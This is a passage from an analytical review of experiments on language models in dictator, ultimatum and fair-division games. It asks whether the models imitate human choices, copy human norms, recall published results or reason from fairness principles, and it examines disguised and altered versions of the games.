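When dividing 200 rupees, Opus 4.1 offered more than twice the share that the villagers offered, but with 2,000 rupees it offered only about half as large a share as they did. These two errors nearly cancel out in the average. The villagers' average also depends on how many people played at each stake, since 201 of the 458 proposers had 20 rupees to divide and only 24 had 20,000. If every stake counted equally, as it does in the models' averages, the villagers' average would be 17%.

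Over these four stakes, the offers of both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 fell at every step, as the villagers' did. At the added stake of 200,000 rupees, GPT-5.1's average rose again to 48%, while Gemini's fell to zero. But Gemini's offers were very low at every stake and did not match the villagers' in size. Opus 4.1's offers did match in size, but they did not follow the same downward trend.

GPT-4's average offer in the ultimatum game, 23%, was also close to the villagers'. But in the dictator game it gave between 48% and 50% at every stake, whereas people usually give less when the other player cannot refuse. Polachek and colleagues attribute this to a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games, which they found in five of the ten models. The wording may have contributed, because the argument that a low offer makes the most money was longer in the ultimatum instructions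 than in the dictator instructions.

Those instructions also make it harder to interpret the finding that several models were more generous than people. GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average, more than double the villagers' 19% but only slightly above the 40% that proposers offer in most other experiments. The villagers had read the same argument for low offers, and the main difference may be that it didn't lower GPT-5.1's offers.

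Polachek and colleagues also tested a version of the ultimatum prompt that repeated the request to respond as if human at the end. Opus 4.1's average offer rose to about 40%, which no longer matched the villagers' offers but did match the usual result elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 now offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs, whatever the stake. A model that copies human choices has to copy a particular group's, and adding one sentence changed which group Opus 4.1 resembled.

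### Models that depart from data they have probably read

If models copied their choices from training text, we would expect them to match human choices well in experiments that the text describes. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, using six dictator games from a well-known 2002 paper by Charness and Rabin. In each game, the dictator picks one of two fixed allocations. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 for each player over an alternative with a larger total. Some games offer no equal split, so a habit of giving half would not determine the choice in every game.

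Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each game 100 times. Without a persona (a description of someone for the model to act as), the models' choices differed considerably from the human subjects', even though the experiment was almost certainly in the training data of all four. The models may not have retained the results, or may have retained them without using them. Either way, training on the human results was not enough to make the models choose as people did.

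The models' choices also differed. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while the other three tended to prefer the larger total. Leng and Yuan found similar differences among the eight models they tested. Most did not act purely from self-interest, but larger GPT and Mistral models showed less self-interest than smaller ones, while larger Llama models showed more. Developers train all these models on large amounts of human text, much of it probably the same, so copying that text cannot by itself explain why their choices differ.

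In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had ten models play 10,000 dictator games each. For every game, Ma gave the model a persona with a random combination of age, sex, education, income, personality type and other traits. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. In some games, the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

Most models gave mainly nothing or half, and gave amounts in between far less often than people do. Ma also checked whether each trait or circumstance changed the gifts in the same direction as in human studies, which show a clear direction for 12 of the 14 factors. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on ten factors and GPT-4o on only two. Two of the smallest models matched it on one factor or none, partly because Ma had to exclude more than 90% of their games for errors.

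Ma also asked the models to predict what a person with the given traits would do, and GPT-4o's predictions agreed with human studies on only four factors. A model that predicts people's choices poorly can hardly copy them well. So where the other results show a model choosing differently from people, it may be predicting human behavior inaccurately rather than following a standard of its own.

### What people do and what they approve of

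Many of the mismatches come from models being more generous than people. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of a dictator game and ran each ten times on eight models. They repeated this with different amounts, units (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) and system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. The models mostly split equally. When they did not, they mostly gave more than half, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main exception. The models were small or are now old, but Araujo and Uhlig also found offers above half.

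Accurate copying of human choices cannot explain such results, since people often keep everything and only rarely give away more than half. Inaccurate copying is harder to rule out. Ma cites work by Capraro and colleagues, who found that even GPT-4o overestimates people's altruism when it predicts their choices in dictator games. If people write about generosity more often than they practise it, a model could learn to overestimate how generous people are and then imitate that exaggerated generosity.

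A model could also be copying what people approve of, which differs from what they do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured approval by asking 1,153 people in the UK to rate every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so they had a reason to report the shared norm rather than a private opinion. Half rated splits made by a person, and the other half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

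The equal split got the highest average rating in both groups. A model that always gives half therefore matches the human norm very well, even though its distance from human choices in Engel's data is 0.83. Any claim that a model's fairness is or isn't "human-like" has to specify whether the model is being compared with the human norm or with human choices.

People apply a third standard when a model acts for someone. Participants rated 8 of the 11 splits, those giving the recipient £7 or less, as less appropriate when a model made them than when a person did. Nearly twice as many people thought the most appropriate choice was to give away the full £10 when a model was choosing as when a person was. So people hold a model to much the same ideal but are less forgiving when it falls short. They may also expect models to behave differently from people, but the experiment measured only what they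 find appropriate.

Approval does less to explain why GPT-4o accepts $1 out of $100. Niszczota and Antoniou note that earlier research found no clear norm for ultimatum responders, so a model has no obvious standard to copy. In a second experiment with 1,505 people in the US, they found that participants considered it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. GPT-4o's answer matches the textbook solution for a purely self-interested responder. The model may therefore produce its choices as dictator and as responder in different ways.

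### Why people fall short of a norm that models meet

A simple formula shows how people can agree on a norm and still give different amounts. Niszczota and Antoniou use a utility function in which falling short of a norm has a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. For a dictator with $10 and a norm of giving $5, the utility of giving g dollars, up to $5, is

U = 10 − g − γ · (5 − g)²

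where γ (gamma) is the strength of the desire to follow the norm. The best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. A dictator with a γ of 0.1 therefore gives nothing, one with a γ of 0.2 gives $2.50, and one with a γ of 0.5 gives $4. All three accept the same norm, and none of them fully meets it, because the first dollar of shortfall costs very little in guilt and is still worth a dollar.

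If money has no value to a language model that plays on its own behalf, the first part of the formula (10 − g) disappears and only the penalty remains. Giving $5 is then a best choice for any positive γ, but so is giving $6 or $10, because the formula has no penalty for exceeding the norm. This would explain both of Einwiller's main results, the frequent equal splits and the tendency to give more rather than less.

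The explanation is speculative, and it works equally well whether the norm comes from familiar phrases about sharing or from a principle of equality. It is still a reason to be cautious about calling models more altruistic than people.

### What else could explain a match

A model can make the same choices as people without copying them. In an ultimatum game, for example, an offer of half could come from a principle of equality or from caution about rejection. Matches can also easily occur by chance, because many answers from both people and models fall on a few round shares, such as nothing and half.

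Horton and colleagues created three kinds of agent by telling a model to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. The agents followed these instructions almost perfectly. The researchers then calculated which mixture of the three best reproduced the human choices in the six Charness–Rabin games. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% self-interested agents, 37% agents concerned with the total payoff, and 10% agents concerned with fairness.

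The researchers tested the mixtures for all four models on two-stage games that they had not used to choose the proportions. The mean squared error between the agents' choices and people's was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without a persona. Each agent in the mixtures applied a single criterion, and none was told to act like a typical person. The imitation was in the proportions, which the researchers had fitted to human data. A distribution of choices can therefore look human even when every choice follows from a rule.

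A match with human choices is better evidence of copying when no plausible principle recommends those choices, just as shared mistakes are better evidence of cheating than shared correct answers. Horton and colleagues found such a match outside the study of fairness. They asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and varied which division the prompt described as the current one. All five favoured whichever division was described as current, as people do. Describing an option this way multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for GPT-4. A model that reasoned only from the merits of the options would have no obvious reason to do this.

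Ma's experiment contains a possible equivalent for fairness. People give less in a dictator game when the rules also allow them to take money, although the equal division is the same under both sets of rules. Seven of the ten models, including GPT-4o, also gave less. A principle of equality does not predict this, so it looks like choice imitation. But allowing players to take money also adds lower possible answers, which would reduce the average even for a model that answered at random. The result is therefore only suggestive, and it would be stronger if the models had shifted in the same way within a fixed range of answers.

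### Why a mismatch does not show reasoning

Choosing differently from people doesn't show that a model reasons about fairness either. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a much larger share when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". No fairness principle could justify that difference, because both names refer to the same thing. The same model became more generous as the amounts grew, whereas people tend to become less so. Opus 4.1 went from 23% to 37% when the stake rose from 20 to 200 rupees, then dropped to 8% at 2,000. That pattern is also unlike people's choices and hard to derive from a principle.

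GPT-4o's equal splits are more promising evidence of reasoning than other mismatches with human choices, because a principle of equality would require them. But most people would also call an equal split appropriate, so norm imitation predicts the same choice in the standard dictator game. Separating the two explanations requires a game in which the familiar answer is no longer the principled one.

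## Whether models recognise the experiment: disguised and altered games

Economists have written about the dictator and ultimatum games for decades, so a model that meets one of them in a prompt may well recognise it. Researchers can test whether this matters by hiding the game behind a different story. The argument they have in mind goes like this:

1. A disguised game has the same payoffs as the original, so a principle of fairness gives the same answer in both.
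2. Models share money in the original game and stop sharing in the disguised one.
3. Their sharing therefore depended on recognising the game, and not on a principle.

The first step holds only if the new story keeps every fact that matters to fairness the same. The third step also needs evidence that recognition caused the difference, since a new story changes many other things about a prompt.

### The dictator game in three framings

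*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, reports the fullest experiment of this kind. The experiment tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a proportion of a pot. If B accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if B refuses, A keeps all of it. A loses nothing if B refuses, so a self-interested A offers nothing.

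They described the game in three ways. In the first-person prompt, the model divides a pot with the user, who is the recipient. In the third-person prompt, the model is Player A in a two-player bargaining game. In the adviser prompt, the model helps Player A choose in the same game and is reminded that Player A wants as many points as possible. The table gives the average offers implied by the paper's regressions for prompts that did not request reasons.

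| Model | As adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

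In the third-person version, eight of the ten models offered close to half. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

The adviser prompt adds a relevant fact, that Player A wants to get the most points, so the low offers in the adviser column do not necessarily show a loss of fairness. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models adjusted their advice to that aim. The advice from OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 is harder to defend, because they still recommended giving away about half.

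The gap between the other two columns is stronger evidence against the idea that the model follows a principle. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% to the user and 44% to Player B, although the payoffs were the same and neither recipient had done anything to deserve more. The third-person prompt, unlike the first-person one, contains the words "bargaining game", which may have led the model to draw on published results.

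Some of the models' stated reasons also suggest recall. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That finding comes from the ultimatum game. In the game Phi 4 was playing, a refusal leaves Player A with the whole pot, so the risk of refusal is no reason to offer anything. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it defended an offer of almost nothing as a bet that the other player would accept it. Both models seem to have mistaken an unusual dictator game for the ultimatum game it resembles. A few quoted answers can't show how often this happened, but such an error is better evidence of recall than an average offer is.

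### Reading the estimates of inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality. With the pot set to 1 and p as the share offered, they give an offer the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the two letters swapped, so α is the dislike of being ahead and β is the dislike of being behind. To allow for variation in a model's answers, the researchers assume it makes each offer with a probability proportional to exp(v/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. They then fit α, β and λ to the offers.

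The published estimates are natural logarithms, so Llama 4 Maverick's α of −1.755 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.17, which is a small dislike of being ahead rather than a liking for it. For the other eight models with estimates, the coefficient ranges from about 1.5 (Phi 4) to 3.7 (OLMo 2). Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick dislikes inequality more than people do. Their human figures, which they attribute to an early version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, are −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β, or 0.42 and 0.49 when converted from logarithms. The later version puts the human averages at 0.467 for aversion to being behind and 0.331 for aversion to being ahead. The two pairs don't match in either order, so it is unclear whether Cook and colleagues swapped the human coefficients when they swapped the letters.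 This doesn't affect the comparison, because all eight model estimates are far above all four human figures.

The exact sizes of the coefficients for being ahead are less reliable. All eight are above 1, a level that Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible in people, but a dictator who always gives half shows only that the coefficient is above 0.5. Any more precise estimate depends on the scatter of the answers and the assumed form of the randomness. The estimates for being behind depend on scatter alone, since giving more than half is never optimal under the formula. The data do show that most of these models usually split the pot equally, which only about one in six human dictators does.

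### Rent, yen and currency trading

Cook and colleagues disguised the game by changing the story and keeping the payoffs. In two stories, a landlord can lower a tenant's rent by some proportion but will receive the full market rent if the tenant leaves. In two others, the user has brought yen home from Japan and can sell it at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance, or exchange it at full value. In the last, a currency trader can offer a position worth $201,000 to an institutional buyer at a discount, and will get the full market price if the buyer declines. In every story, the owner makes the most money by offering no discount.

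The results for the two Llama 4 models are the most striking. Their offers fell to zero in the yen and currency-trading stories. Five other models show a less tidy pattern:

| Model | Offer as Player A | Rent reduction, two landlord stories | Discount on the yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 22% and 6% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 16% and 6% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 23% and 23% | 16% |
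| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 26% and 28% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% and 12% | 0% |

Offers mostly fell, but Gemma 3 conceded more to a tenant than it ever gave to Player B. Its selfishness depended on the story just as the other models' generosity did. (One of the landlord prompts asks what reduction the tenant should expect, so it calls for a prediction and not a choice.)

Phi 4's discount of 53% is odd, because few people would sell an acquaintance $100 worth of yen for $47 and no obvious principle requires it. The model may tend to answer "about half" whenever a prompt asks for a proportion between 0 and 1, which would also explain its offers in the undisguised game. None of the five models gave a clearly larger discount to a best friend than to an acquaintance, though a model that closely imitated human behaviour would be expected to.

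The story had a much more consistent effect than the persona a model was given. Cook and colleagues assigned the models 60 different personas, which explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other models they report.

### Why an unfair answer to the disguise can be principled

The currency-trading story changes more than the dictator game's name, so the comparison does not establish that the Llama models shared only because they recognised the game. In the original, two players must divide a pot that belongs to neither of them. In the disguised version, the trader already owns the position, and the other party is a financial institution with no claim to it. A discount would be a gift to a company, and someone who sincerely believes in splitting windfalls equally could consistently refuse to give it.

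People would probably behave the same way. Cook and colleagues designed the stories to increase social distance, because earlier experiments had found that people give less when the other party is more remote or anonymous. A model that accurately imitated human choices would therefore also concede less to an institutional buyer. So would a model that imitated human norms, because children aren't taught to share with institutions such as currency desks. Principled reasoning, recall and both kinds of imitation all predict a drop, so observing one does not favour any of them.

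Part of the drop may come from the model's role rather than the disguise. The currency-trading prompt asks what the trader should choose, which makes the model an adviser, and both Llama models already offered 1–2% as advisers in the undisguised game. The adviser prompt in that game states a goal and the trading prompt does not, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they are more similar to each other than either is to a prompt that tells the model it is Player A.

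Cook and colleagues report that, judging by the models' written reasoning, the disguise seems to work at least partly by steering the models away from the academic literature. They say they do not try to separate the influence of prior knowledge from that of preferences. Their experiment shows that these models' generosity depends on the story in which the game is presented, but leaves open whether that is a defect.

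### Changing the payoffs and keeping the game

An altered game can be a useful test even if the model recognises it, because the familiar answer is now a mistake. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026, published in August or later) includes such a test in a larger study of twelve small open-weight models. Each game came in four versions: the standard one, one with a new cover story and the same payoffs, one with a new surface and shifted numbers, and one whose payoffs no longer reward the result that people usually produce.

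In the ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points. In the fourth version, a responder who refuses an offer is guaranteed 40 points instead of nothing, so accepting 30 is now worse than refusing.

At first, the same model played both proposer and responder, and most models never made an offer in the range where this matters. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points), with twenty games at each offer, under both the old and the new payoffs.

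Suppose that a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing. A payoff maximiser compares the offer only with the 40 points it would get by refusing. A script follower does what people are known for in the ordinary game, refusing low offers (here, anything below 30) and accepting the rest. An inequality-averse player with average human weights loses 0.467 for each point it is behind and 0.331 for each point it is ahead. Refusing puts this player 40 points ahead, so refusing is worth 40 − 0.331 × 40 = 26.8. Accepting 30 puts it 40 points behind, which is worth 30 − 0.467 × 40 = 11.3. Accepting 45 puts it only 10 points behind, which is worth 45 − 0.467 × 10 = 40.3.

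| Responder | Offer of 30 | Offer of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Refuses, since 40 beats 30 | Accepts, since 45 beats 40 |
| Script follower | Accepts, as in the ordinary game | Accepts, as in the ordinary game |
| Inequality-averse player | Refuses, since 26.8 beats 11.3 | Accepts, since 40.3 beats 26.8 |

All three players give the same answer to an offer of 45. At 30, only the script follower answers differently. With these coefficients, the payoff maximiser and the inequality-averse player agree on all nine offers in the altered game. They differ only in the ordinary game, where the payoff maximiser accepts even 10 points while the inequality-averse player refuses 10 and 20. The altered game can therefore show that a model is responding to the payoffs, but determining whether it also cares about fairness requires comparing both versions.

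Bin Tareaf classes a model as following the new payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit them, as following the script if at most 30% do, and as mixed otherwise. This rule works badly on the nine offers. The script follower described above gets only the offers of 30, 33 and 37 wrong, so it scores six out of nine, or 67%, and counts as mixed. A model that refuses every offer gets the same score. Bin Tareaf warns that refusing nearly everything can produce a high score, and instead relies on the threshold at which each model switches from refusing to accepting.

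### What the twelve models did

Only R1-Distill, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold for accepting offers where the new payoffs require. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was the only reasoning-trained model in the study, and it completed only part of the full set of games.

Two others moved in the right direction, Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short, which seems too strict for Qwen2.5-7B, because a responder loses nothing by refusing 40 points when a refusal also pays 40. Qwen2.5-14B and a Mistral model moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including 10 points when refusing would have paid 40. Two models refused practically every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting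 always pays.

In these last cases, Qwen3-8B's responses to the changed payoffs make it doubtful that the model was weighing payoffs at all. This matters for interpreting other studies, because in the ordinary ultimatum game a model that accepts every offer may look generous or rational, and one that refuses every offer may look strongly committed to fairness.

The paper's main example of a remembered answer comes from Qwen3-32B. The model had no threshold for refusing offers in the ordinary game but had one in the altered game, where it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively by doing so. Bin Tareaf points out that people are known to refuse offers below roughly this level, and concludes that the model had memorised the threshold.

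The thresholds could also come from a player who doesn't mind being behind but mildly dislikes being ahead, with a coefficient of 0.2. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, refusing is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to this player, who therefore refuses 30 and accepts 33. In the ordinary game the same player accepts every offer. Such preferences would be unusual in a person, but GPT-4o's choices as dictator and responder show the same asymmetry. Memorisation may still be the better explanation for Qwen3-32B, but the thresholds alone are not enough to establish that.

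Another game in the study, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives clearer evidence of a remembered script. Two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and people often defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable. Qwen3-32B then cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Neither the payoffs nor any obvious principle of fairness gives a reason to defect at the end.

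All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems, but they show that a model can produce an ordinary-looking pattern of offers and refusals without responding sensibly to the payoff from refusing.

### Forty descriptions of the same game

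A single disguise can mislead because of an incidental detail in its story. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, used 40 alternative descriptions of each of seven economic tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games. ChatGPT wrote most of the descriptions. The possible actions, the payoffs and the other party's role stayed the same. For example, the recipient in the dictator game was always "Recipient #27".

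They call behaviour portable if what one learns about a model from some descriptions also holds for another. To measure this, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's answer from the amounts at stake, using several descriptions, and fitted a second formula to a description left out of the first fit. They then paired each formula's predictions for the left-out description with the model's actual answers, and compared the two sets of pairs using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

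Averaged over four models, the distance was 0.052 for choosing between lotteries, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator game. Dong and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over least in tasks that invite ideas such as fairness and reciprocity.

The direction of that finding is plausible, but the method exaggerates its size. It sorts predictions into 20 bins and counts a prediction that lands in the neighbouring bin as a complete mismatch. Suppose a dictator divides pots of $250 to $2,000 and gives exactly 50% under most descriptions and 48% under the one left out. The bins are then about $44 wide and the two predictions for each pot differ by about $22 on average, so roughly half of the pairs fall into different bins. A shift of two percentage points would produce a distance of about 0.5, close to the reported average. The lottery task probably gets a lower score partly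 because its only answers are A and B. Many predictions then share each combination of bin and answer, so one that leaves a bin can be replaced by another that enters it.

Another measure in the same paper makes the effect of descriptions look smaller. In the ultimatum game, the formula fitted to other descriptions had a typical prediction error only about 4% larger than the formula fitted to the description itself. In the lottery task, the difference was about 0.3%. Descriptions do seem to matter more in the ultimatum game than in a lottery, but for these models, ignoring them increased prediction error only modestly on average.

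Asking for step-by-step reasoning made behaviour more portable overall, with a large improvement in games with an explicit payoff table. In the ultimatum game, however, it made behaviour less portable, raising the distance by about a fifth. Dong and colleagues suggest that writing out reasons can make a model focus more on the fairness themes of a particular story. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which did well on three tasks, not including the dictator and ultimatum games.

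### How often models see through a disguise

All of these tests assume that a new story prevents recognition, which is doubtful for current models. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe in four ways and counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named the game. The mildest disguise only changes the markers and leaves out the name. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and win with three that add up to 15, which is tic-tac-toe played on a hidden magic square. A third adds 5 to every number, and a fourth turns the original numbers into a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

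The first percentage in each cell is the share of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe. The second is the share of moves that were the best possible against a perfect opponent, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Disguise | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| New markers | 49% / 97% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 95% |
| Numbers adding up to 15 | 58% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 92% / 99% |
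| Every number raised by 5 | 44% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 26% / 99% |
| River crossing | 71% / 99% | 98% / 100% | 19% / 70% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro named the game in 98% of the river-crossing summaries, even though nothing in that story looks like a board. Actual recognition rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. A disguise that seems thorough to a researcher may not stop a model from recognising the game, so a model that keeps sharing in a disguised dictator game could still be recalling the original.

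A model could also play well without naming the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 26% of summaries when every number was 5 higher, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. It played much worse in the river-crossing story, where it named the game slightly less often. But that story was also longer and harder to follow, and the model wrote about four times as much per move as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so it may have played worse because it had trouble working out the rules.

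These rates may not carry over to fairness games because, unlike tic-tac-toe, dividing money has no best move that a program can calculate. But Bin Tareaf found a compatible result with economic games. When he asked the models separately whether they could name each experiment, their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured. So a model's ability to identify a game does not show that its choice came from memory.

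### What a decisive test would hold constant

A better disguise would change the story but keep everything that could matter to fairness the same. In both versions, the money should belong to nobody beforehand, and the two parties should be equally distant from each other. The model's role, its stated goal (if any), the stake, the options and the consequences of a refusal should also match.

The order of the answers needs the same care. In one of Bin Tareaf's other experiments, groups of agents had to agree on a name from a list. When every agent saw the names in the same order, several models agreed immediately, as if from memory. When each agent got its own order, the five models he could compare directly needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a stable agreement, rather than 50, the fewest at which his test could detect one.

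Varying the story and the payoffs together would also help. Suppose a model has $100 to divide in an ordinary dictator game. In the disguised version, a bus company owes two strangers a joint refund of $100, and one of them fills in the form that divides it. The altered version of each triples whatever goes to the other person. Giving $25 then leaves both people with $75, while giving half leaves the giver with $50 and the other person with $150.

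| Rule behind the answer | Game | Refund | Game, gifts tripled | Refund, gifts tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal final amounts | $50 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Remembered result of giving half | $50 | No prediction | $50 | No prediction |
| Habit of halving | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Largest amount for oneself | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A model that maximises the combined total would instead give away everything when gifts triple, so an answer other than $25 would not by itself rule out that the model is following a principle. Researchers should wait until after the game to ask whether the model recognises it, and should ask in a separate conversation, so that the question can't prompt the memory it is meant to detect. Economists have also run dictator games in which gifts grow, so a single multiplier might have a known answer, and researchers should use several, including unusual ones. If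 gifts are multiplied by m, equal final amounts require giving 100/(1 + m) dollars, which is $40 for a multiplier of 1.5 and about $27 for one of 2.7.

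## Allocation problems that have no familiar answer

Even an altered game starts from a game the model knows. Researchers can instead set problems for which nobody has a stock answer, such as dividing a handful of objects among three people who value them differently. The reasoning behind this approach is:

1. A principle of fairness gives an answer wherever the relevant facts are available, including in cases that nobody has discussed.
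2. A model that reasons from a principle can therefore carry it over to a new problem.
3. A model that imitates has nothing to copy in a new problem, so it will answer erratically or fall back on a habit that fits badly.
4. The way a model handles new problems therefore shows whether it reasons or imitates.

The second step requires the model to be able to do the necessary arithmetic, and the third requires the problem to be really new to it, neither of which is easy to guarantee.

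### Four criteria that pick four allocations

When two strangers divide $10, several ideas of fairness lead to the same answer. Giving each person $5 is the equal division, the only one in which neither would rather have the other's share, and the one that leaves the worse-off person with the most. These ideas can lead to different answers when the strangers divide objects, because two people can value the same object differently.

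Hosseini and Khanna illustrate this with three goods. Person 1 values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. A bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values, and whoever divides the goods may throw any of them away. In the table, vᵢ(S) is person i's value for bundle S, and Xᵢ is the bundle person i receives.

| Criterion | What it requires | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values |
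|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | Smallest gap between the highest and the lowest vᵢ(Xᵢ) | C | A | 35 and 35 |
| Envy-freeness | vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every pair of people | A | B | 45 and 40 |
| Maximin | The lowest vᵢ(Xᵢ) is as high as possible | A | B and C | 45 and 65 |
| Utilitarian welfare | The sum of all vᵢ(Xᵢ) is as high as possible | A and C | B | 80 and 40 |

The equal allocation discards B. It isn't envy-free, because Person 1 would rather have A, and it is wasteful, because giving A to Person 1 and B to Person 2 would leave both better off. That allocation is envy-free but leaves C unassigned. If Person 2 also got C, Person 1 would value Person 2's bundle at 55 and their own at 45. If Person 1 got C instead, Person 2 would value Person 1's bundle at 60 and their own at 40. No way of handing out all three goods avoids envy.

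The maximin allocation leaves Person 1 envious but ensures that nobody gets less than 45. The utilitarian allocation gives each good to whoever values it most, which raises the total to 120 but leaves Person 2 with half as much as Person 1. There are therefore several defensible ways to divide these goods "fairly", and a model's choice among them can show which criterion it follows, if any.

### Ten problems that people had already answered

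For their main experiment, Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007. Each involves dividing three to six goods among two or three people, and three problems also include a small sum of money to divide. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem, and told the models there were no correct or incorrect answers. The table gives the share of answers that met each criterion. An answer can meet several criteria or none.

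| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

Hosseini and Khanna conclude that models favour envy-freeness where people favour equal outcomes. The claim about people is well supported, but only Claude produced envy-free allocations more often than people did. Envy-freeness is also easier to achieve than equality. In the problem with six goods, 28 allocations are envy-free and only one is perfectly equal. The models differ from people mainly in that they hardly ever choose an equal allocation unless it is also envy-free.

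In one problem with four goods and three people, the equal allocation is worth 45 to each person. About a third of human respondents chose it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. The most common answer from both GPT-4o (43%) and Claude (57%) was an allocation worth 48, 60 and 52, which is envy-free, satisfies maximin and leaves everyone better off than the equal allocation does. Llama mostly proposed an allocation worth 48, 20 and 97, which has the highest total value.

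These answers are evidence against choice imitation, and also against recall, since the human results had been in print for years and the models did not reproduce them. They are weaker evidence against the models' fairness, because someone who thinks that equality is not worth making everyone worse off would also have rejected 45 each.

### A procedure that can pass for a principle

When the models explained their answers, they often described a greedy procedure, handing out goods one at a time to people who value them highly. Claude often tried to give each person a single favourite and threw the rest away if necessary. This kind of procedure can produce an envy-free allocation without checking for envy, so we can't tell from the result alone that the model was applying envy-freeness as a criterion.

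When the numbers change, repeating the same procedure and applying the criterion can lead to different allocations. Hosseini and Khanna made such changes for another purpose, to see whether larger inequalities would push the models towards equal outcomes. One of the original problems has a minor good that is worth 7 to everyone. After each person has received a favourite, giving the minor good to anyone would cause envy, so throwing it away makes sense. In the new version, the favourites are worth 65, 55 and 45 to their owners and the minor good is worth 10. Giving it to person 3 now causes no envy and raises the lowest value from 45 to 55.

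GPT-4o gave the minor good to Person 3 in 53% of its answers and threw it away in 17%. Claude threw it away in 57% and Gemini in 80%, although doing so now helped nobody. GPT-4o's answers fit the new facts fairly well, while Claude's and Gemini's look like a habitual response that suited the old numbers.

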